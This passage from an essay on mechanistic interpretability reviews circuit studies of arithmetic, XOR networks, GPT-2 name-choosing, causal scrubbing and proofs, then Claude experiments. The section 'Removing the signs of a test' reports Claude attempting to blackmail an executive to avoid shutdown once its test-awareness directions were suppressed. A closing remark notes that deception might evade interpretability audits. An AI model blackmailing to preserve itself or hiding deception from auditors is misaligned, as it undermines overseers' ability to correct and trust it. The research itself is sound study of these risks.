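| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Read and write positions on circles | Adds by rotation |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Estimate the sum or look up its last digit | Combines an estimate with an exact last digit |

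The descriptions of the parts are largely compatible. We could describe a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 as implementing a narrow rule, detecting one position on the circle with period 10, or detecting one possible result of the last-digit path. Nikankin and colleagues already regarded earlier findings about circular features as an incomplete account of the mechanism, not a mistaken one.

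Two of the studies examined GPT-J and Pythia and reached different conclusions about how they add. Nikankin and colleagues show that individual neurons follow narrow rules, but this doesn't establish how the whole network adds. An AND gate also follows a narrow rule, and a machine made of such gates can still add by carrying. The circle that Kantamneni and Tegmark found represents the sum, which is evidence of an intermediate result but not of how the model computed it. A table of memorised digit sums could have put the model at the same point on the circle.

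An interchange intervention could show whether GPT-J's later layers depend on this intermediate result. A researcher would run the model on 36 + 59 and, after layer 18, replace the representation of the sum with the one from 22 + 31, leaving the representations of 36 and 59 unchanged. GPT-J should then answer 53 if its later layers use the sum, but still answer 95 if its later neurons respond directly to the two original numbers. I expect 53, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of later neurons mostly depends on the sum. The narrow rules in those layers would then be part of a single step in a larger algorithm, the step that turns the sum into an answer.

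Even if GPT-J answered 53, we wouldn't know whether it had produced the sum by rotation or from a table. To find out, a researcher could look for neurons that matter only for adding 6 and 9. If there is a table, disabling them should spoil 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not 37 + 58. If the model uses one operation for all pairs of digits, the damage should be more widespread. The result could easily fall in between, because a layer could carry out a rotation with different neurons handling different parts of the circle. It would then be correct to say both that the layer performs a rotation and that its neurons act as a table.

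Haiku's mistakes could also be a test. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is 10 less than the correct answer, 95. A model that combines an estimate with an exact last digit should therefore sometimes be wrong by exactly 10, in either direction. If it instead sometimes failed to carry, like the register with the jammed wheel, those errors would always be 10 too low.

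The three accounts could also all be right, but about different models. GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 read each number in these experiments as a single token, while some other models read one digit at a time. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both point out that models that read single digits may need a different method.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

So far, we have assumed that enough evidence would favor one account of a network over all others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this assumption on networks small enough for the researchers to check a very large number of explanations. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 only if its two inputs differ.

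There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. We could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and output 1 if the first check is true and the second is false. Or we could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check is true. The two procedures have different intermediate results, so at most one of them should describe a network in which each neuron has a single job.

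The researchers first tested every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent ways to do so per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches didn't need elaborate redescriptions of the activity, unlike those that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained networks.

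One circuit can have several consistent labellings. In a simplified example, the first two neurons of a network each add the two inputs, and the third is active only when both inputs are 1. The output is half the sum of the first two neurons, minus twice the third.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
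| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To describe the first neuron as a gate, we have to decide which of its values count as "on". It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count, and an AND gate if only 2 does. We have the same choice for the second neuron, but the third can only be an AND gate. Of the four combinations, only the one with three AND gates is inconsistent, because the labels would be the same for 0, 0 and 0, 1, although the outputs differ.

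Part of the trouble is that we insisted on describing the neurons as gates. "The first neuron counts the 1s" is a better description, and it doesn't require us to choose between OR and AND. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in whether they include a neuron or connection that has no effect. And if a network contains spare copies of a mechanism, we should expect several circuits to work. For example, any one of three voting computers can multiply without the other two, so each is a "perfect circuit" for multiplication. This makes the totals less surprising, but it doesn't explain how two different algorithms could both match the same network perfectly under intervention.

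The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. As the researchers increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The true counts are probably higher, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

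Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. A network that learns many tasks might therefore have fewer explanations for each than these small networks did. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

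### Does an explanation have to be unique?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers the reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Several explanations might work equally well for predicting what a network will do or for changing it. Physicists can describe the same motion in terms of forces or energy without having to abandon either description. For example, in a dispute about whether distributed alignment search can activate pathways that a model doesn't normally use, one reply was that the method's explanations can still help us predict and control the model.

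This is a good reply if someone has tested the predictions we care about. But explanations that have led to the same predictions so far may lead to different ones about the effect of damaging a particular neuron. An engineer who wants to repair the network then needs to know which explanation to trust.

In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. It is also unclear why one extra neuron should rule out an otherwise good explanation. The researchers think stricter tests are more promising. For example, anyone who leaves components out of a circuit could be required to show that those components make no difference, and an explanation could be required to pass several kinds of test. Even then, they accept that some networks may never have a unique explanation.

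We can still draw conclusions about a part if all the explanations that pass our tests agree about it. In the small network above, every consistent labelling makes the third neuron an AND gate, so we can call it one without choosing between the labellings. We can't conclude that the first neuron is an OR gate, even though it has that label in an explanation that fits the network perfectly.

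## When does a finding about one component support a claim about the whole system?

We can know that the third neuron is an AND gate without knowing how the network computes XOR. The gate could be the main step, a correction to other steps or a spare part, depending on what the other neurons do. In this network it is a correction, because it brings the output back to 0 when both inputs are 1. Researchers usually study a component to understand the system it belongs to, so they need to know what else they have to find out first.

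### A component that is right 95% of the time

In an invented example, a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Researchers find a component that responds to words of praise and abuse, and they test it on 1,000 reviews. In 950 of them, the words mean what they seem to mean, and the component classifies the review correctly. The other 50 contain a negation, such as "not good", and the component classifies them incorrectly. A second route through the network handles these, so the network as a whole gets all 1,000 right.

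The researchers announce that the network judges reviews by their words of praise and abuse, because this accounts for 95% of cases. Then someone tries other reviews. (All the numbers in this table are invented too.)

| | Plain reviews | Reviews with a negation | Component alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 950 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| Another website | 600 | 400 | 60% | 100% |
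| Negations only | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row. The 95% figure depended on both the component and the mix of test reviews, so it was bound to fall when that mix changed.

The researchers also don't know how the two routes combine. The second route might detect a negation and reverse the component's output, or it might have memorised phrases such as "not good" and "not bad" and override the component when they appear. The component alone scores 95% either way. But if we disable the component, the reversing network fails on every kind of review, because it has no output to reverse, while the memorising network still handles the negations it has memorised. Only the reversing network will correctly classify "not luminous", which isn't in the training data.

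To get from the component to the network, the researchers would need:

1. a statement of the task and of the range of inputs that the claim covers;
2. evidence that the rest of the network uses the component's output (a copy with no outgoing connections would also be right about 95% of the reviews);
3. an account of any other routes to the same behaviour;
4. an account of how the routes combine;
5. a test on inputs that played no part in finding the component.

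Even when all five conditions are met, the inference isn't a proof, because the network could still behave unexpectedly on the next review. Weaker claims need fewer conditions. The first two are enough to claim that a component contributes to the verdict on plain reviews, but the claim that the network weighs words and reverses the result after a negation needs all five.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

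Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to meet several of these needs at once. They studied how GPT-2 Small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and proposed that it follows three steps:

1. Find the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

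They matched these steps to kinds of attention head. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, including backup heads that copy names when the usual ones are disabled.

They measured the behaviour as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, a difference that averaged 3.56 points. They then ran three tests on the circuit.

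*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit on its own behaves like the model. When the researchers set every head outside the circuit to its average activity, the correct name still led by about 3.10 points, or 87% of the original lead.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses. If *C* is the circuit, *M* the model and *K* some set of heads in the circuit, we remove *K* from both and compare the leads that remain:

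incompleteness = | lead for *C* without *K* − lead for *M* without *K* |.

The gap between the circuit's performance and the model's should be small whichever heads we remove from both. This test is stricter than faithfulness because it can expose a route that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that had no backup heads. The smaller circuit was about as faithful, but when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, the model did much better than the smaller circuit.

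*Minimality* requires that every head in the circuit matter. Removing one head may change nothing if another can take over its function, so the researcher may remove some other heads first. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the lead by little more than 1%.

The full circuit also did well on completeness until the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads. Removing some of these sets left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 points apart, a gap almost as large as the original lead. The circuit is therefore still missing something, but the heads in these sets were of several kinds and had no obvious job in common, so nobody could say what was missing.

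The researchers also kept all the MLPs running and left their role for later work. Disabling any single MLP outside the first layer usually did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task at all without the MLPs in the later layers. The 87% is therefore a score for 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on new inputs by using it to predict when GPT-2 would make mistakes. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence makes both names occur twice, so the algorithm's second step discards both. With this insertion, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

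The algorithm predicted a weakness on sentences that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit, which is good evidence that it describes something real about the model. But the algorithm as stated gives no answer on those sentences, and the model still preferred the right name about three times out of four, so something else must be helping. Wang and colleagues accept that they don't fully understand these cases, and that someone could have thought of the examples without knowing the circuit.

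### How far do the scores depend on the test?

The 87% figure depends on several choices, including what Wang and colleagues put in place of the missing heads. Setting heads to zero gave erratic results. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved what those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to work out. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

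They also had to choose what to count as success. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, for the same model on the same kind of sentence, probably because "Mary" has to beat every other word, not just "John", to be the model's answer. Explaining how GPT-2 chooses between the two names therefore does not fully explain how it finishes the sentence.

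The choice of sentences also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits on one variant of the task and tested them on other variants. The table gives results for GPT-2 circuits containing 5% of the model's connections. A perfect match with the whole model scores 1, and no circuit scores 0.

| Circuit found on | Tested on two-person sentences | Tested on sentences with filler | Tested on three-person sentences |
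|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person sentences | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| Sentences with filler | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Three-person sentences | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.85 |

The filler circuit scored 0.33 on two-person sentences but −0.18 on three-person sentences. Surprisingly, it did better on two-person sentences than the circuit found on those sentences. All these circuits scored poorly, which may reflect the quick method that found them and the 5% limit more than GPT-2 itself. *MIB* reported nearly perfect scores for the same model and task, using a related method and averaging over circuits of many sizes. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sentences used, the size of the circuit and the method.

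*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the requirements into statistical tests of how well a circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit has unnecessary parts. The paper applied these tests to six published circuits. Such tests make scores easier to compare, but the researcher still has to choose the inputs.

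### Exchanges that should make no difference

A faithful circuit may contain the right components even if the researcher's explanation of them is wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test the explanation. Researchers usually use interchange interventions to check that the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. In causal scrubbing, they instead make changes that should have no effect if the explanation is right, and check that the behaviour stays the same.

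Suppose we claim that the carry wheel in a cash register records whether the units digits add up to 10 or more, and nothing else. To test this, we can run the register on 37 + 48 but set the wheel as it would be for 26 + 57. Both sums need a carry, so the display should still read 85. If the wheel also recorded something about the tens digits, the total might come out wrong. Our claim also treats the cash drawer as irrelevant to the adding, so we can set the drawer as it would be after any sum, and the display should still read 85.

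In a neural network, a computer makes all the exchanges that the hypothesis allows, using randomly chosen inputs. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes testing a hypothesis about what information each part holds and how the model combines it. This covers the third and fourth needs in the list. If the model also uses a second route that the hypothesis doesn't mention, the exchanges will scramble it and the model's behaviour will get worse.

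Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether parentheses balance. The parentheses model is useful to test because Wen and colleagues found that attention patterns are a poor guide to how such networks work, and causal scrubbing doesn't rely on how those patterns look.

A vague hypothesis can pass too easily, though. If we claim only that the carry wheel depends on both numbers in full, we may only replace the wheel's position for 37 + 48 with itself, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. Passing is stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many exchanges. Even then, the result may not hold for inputs outside the collection used in the test.

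### From an explanation to a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses knowledge of a model's parts to prove that the whole model is right at least a certain proportion of the time. Running the model on every possible input would also prove this, but that usually takes far too long. If we understand how the parts work, we may be able to cover many inputs with one argument.

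Their models were small transformers, with one layer and no MLPs, that pick the largest number in a list. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Suppose also that the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it. We can check the attention for each pair of different numbers with only 2,016 comparisons. If the larger number in a pair always gets at least ten times as much attention as the smaller one, then the largest of four numbers gets at least 10/13 of the attention, or 77%. If the model scores each number by the attention it gets, it always picks the largest, and we have proved this without running the model on any list.

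An explanation is never this exact for a trained network. Suppose three other parts of the model have small effects that we can't explain, and each could reduce the right answer's lead by up to 0.2. Without these effects, the lead is at least 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the effects add up to 0.6 and exceed that lead, so the proof fails even though they may usually cancel out. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and regard them as a key obstacle to such proofs.

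*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes an explanation of a model, along with the model's weights, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. An accurate explanation gives a stronger bound and a shorter proof. A mistaken explanation weakens the bound but does not make it false, because the program still checks the weights. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the strength of its bound.

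Proof is the only method here that gives certainty about a whole model. But Gross and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head passes on, and the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the models. A bound on accuracy also applies only to the inputs it covers, so adding the number 64 to the lists would require redoing the proof from the start.

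### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied the last requirement on the list in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether a step found on ordinary inputs could predict which unfamiliar inputs a model would get right. Most of their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

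One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, goes like this for sentences about Mary and John:

1. On ordinary sentences, find the activity that records whether the right name is the first or the second of the two.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar sentence, perhaps with names in another language, and save that activity.
3. Put it into the model's runs on several ordinary sentences that it gets right.
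4. If those runs now output the name in the position that the unfamiliar sentence calls for, predict that the model got the unfamiliar sentence right.

For example, the saved activity may mean "first". We insert it while the model processes a sentence about Anna and Paul, where the right answer is Paul, the second name. If the model now answers "Anna", the activity still has its usual effect. The idea is that a model that reaches an answer by its usual steps has probably reached the right one.

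The study compared this with two methods that predict errors without an account of the algorithm. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier on the activity at the last token of the prompt. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for the best version of each method on three of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input.

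| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy | Model's own probability | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | Language of the names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Saying whether a price is within a range | Currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | A distracting passage | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

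On the ordinary price questions, the classifier had scored 0.96, against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. It had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers in dollars but not in another currency. Overall, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

The advantage was small for the exam questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format, so there is no single known algorithm to check. The method is also sensitive to how outputs are worded. On the price questions, it scored 0.62 when it compared the first few words of each output and 0.86 when the researchers extracted the answer itself.

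Huang and colleagues also found that exchanging some early-layer activity strongly affected the output, but that this activity was a poor guide to whether the answer would be right. They think the model easily computes these early steps whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. The exchange alone would have given them good evidence that the model uses the steps, but would not have shown how far the steps determine the answer.

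Geiger and colleagues use these results to defend computational explanation. They think a model succeeds with a new currency when it fits the new input into a template it already has. So far, the evidence supports predictions only about whether an answer is right, not about what a model will output when its usual steps break down.

### Planning a rhyme

Claims about large commercial models are usually broader than "this model chooses between two names". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its experiments provide evidence about three such claims.

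The Jacobian lens is a tool that gives each word in a model's vocabulary a direction in the model's activity. It finds each direction by measuring how small changes in the activity affect what the model outputs next or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Strong activity along the "spider" direction would, on average, make the model more likely to output "spider" at some point. Researchers can swap two words by exchanging the amounts of activity along their directions and leaving the rest unchanged.

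The first claim is that Claude plans its rhymes. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The "fight" direction was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with the "light" direction, the line ended in "morning light".

The new ending is not very surprising, since the "light" direction by definition makes the model more likely to say "light" later. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative because the changed word comes before the rhyme, which suggests that the activity for the last word influences the words that lead up to it.

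Another possible explanation is that activity for "light" brings up "morning" by association, since the two words often appear together, and "light" then follows naturally. A better test would swap in a rhyme that requires a different sentence structure and check whether the earlier words change to fit it.

The experiment is evidence that, in this couplet, activity representing a possible rhyme affected an earlier word. To conclude that Claude generally plans its verse, we would need to know how often this happens and whether Claude can also rhyme by writing most of a line and then finding a word that fits. In a separate experiment, suppressing the strongest word directions made Sonnet 4.5 worse at sonnets than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the suppression removed far more than planned rhymes.

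### Removing the signs of a test

The second claim is that Claude behaves well because it recognises it is being tested. In the scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails.

The researchers chose a list of these words, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "testing", and removed their directions from the middle and later layers at every token. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

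| | Normal | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The fall from 71% to 3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are directions for saying words like "testing". Removing them should make the model say such words less often, whether or not it still represents the scenario as a test in some other way. The change in blackmail is harder to explain this way, because the words associated with the removed directions don't describe blackmail.

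Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour here, but not the only one. This seems right, because the model still refused in 93% of runs with the directions removed, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Saying that Claude behaves well only because it spots the test would attribute the whole behaviour to one contributing part.

We also can't conclude that Claude would attempt blackmail in 7% of real cases. The six prompts are versions of one scenario. The removal may have affected more than test awareness, since a model could use a direction for "fake" to judge whether an email is genuine. And if the runs were independent, zero attempts in 180 runs would be compatible with a normal rate of up to about 1.7%.

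### A global workspace

The third claim is the broadest. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude has something that functions similarly. It consists of combinations of the word directions, around 25 of which are typically active at once.

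There is strong evidence that the model uses this activity. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers replaced the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appears in the question or the answer. Across 50 questions that need one unstated intermediate step like this, a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

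The researchers also looked for other routes. They found the activity for an intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the activity, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. To test whether the remainder was a second route, they swapped it again while holding the word directions at their normal values. The answer then changed in 6% of trials, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through the word directions.

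A workspace also has to serve many processes, so if we swap "France" for "China", the model should give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. It did so in the example Gurnee and colleagues describe. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

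Some behaviour doesn't depend on the supposed workspace. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its internal direction for the word "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. So the model as a whole used information about the language in at least two ways, and only one of them went through the direction for the word.

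The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Doing this over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step almost to zero. It hardly affected performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice exams and finding answers in a text, but greatly worsened it on summaries, translation and open trivia questions.

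Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. But the unaffected tasks mostly require the model to choose or copy an answer, while many of the impaired ones require it to produce its own wording, and removing directions for words might simply make that harder. Two results are evidence against this alternative explanation. Performance fell most on the questions with an unstated step, even though they need only a short answer. Mathematical word problems were less affected when the model wrote out its working, even though that takes more words.

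The claim could also become true by definition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define a model's automatic processing as whatever doesn't depend on these directions. If we did, no experiment could show that flexible processing sometimes bypasses them. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to specify which tasks are flexible before suppressing the directions.

The experiments support the view that Claude relies on a small part of its activity to report what it represents and to combine unstated steps, and can do much of its routine work without that part. This claim about the whole model is better supported than the claim about rhymes, because the researchers tested several models and many tasks, and checked other routes. It doesn't extend to everything the model does. The researchers say that practised misbehaviour might bypass the workspace, so an auditor who finds no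 sign of deception there can't conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

The experiments don't show that Claude is built like the brain that the theory describes. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found separate specialised processors or signals that loop back, and they are unsure whether competition for the workspace is as sharp in Claude as in the theory's account of the brain. They also take no position on whether Claude has experiences, though Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss consciousness in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. Either nothing like a workspace operates there, or the lens can't detect it.
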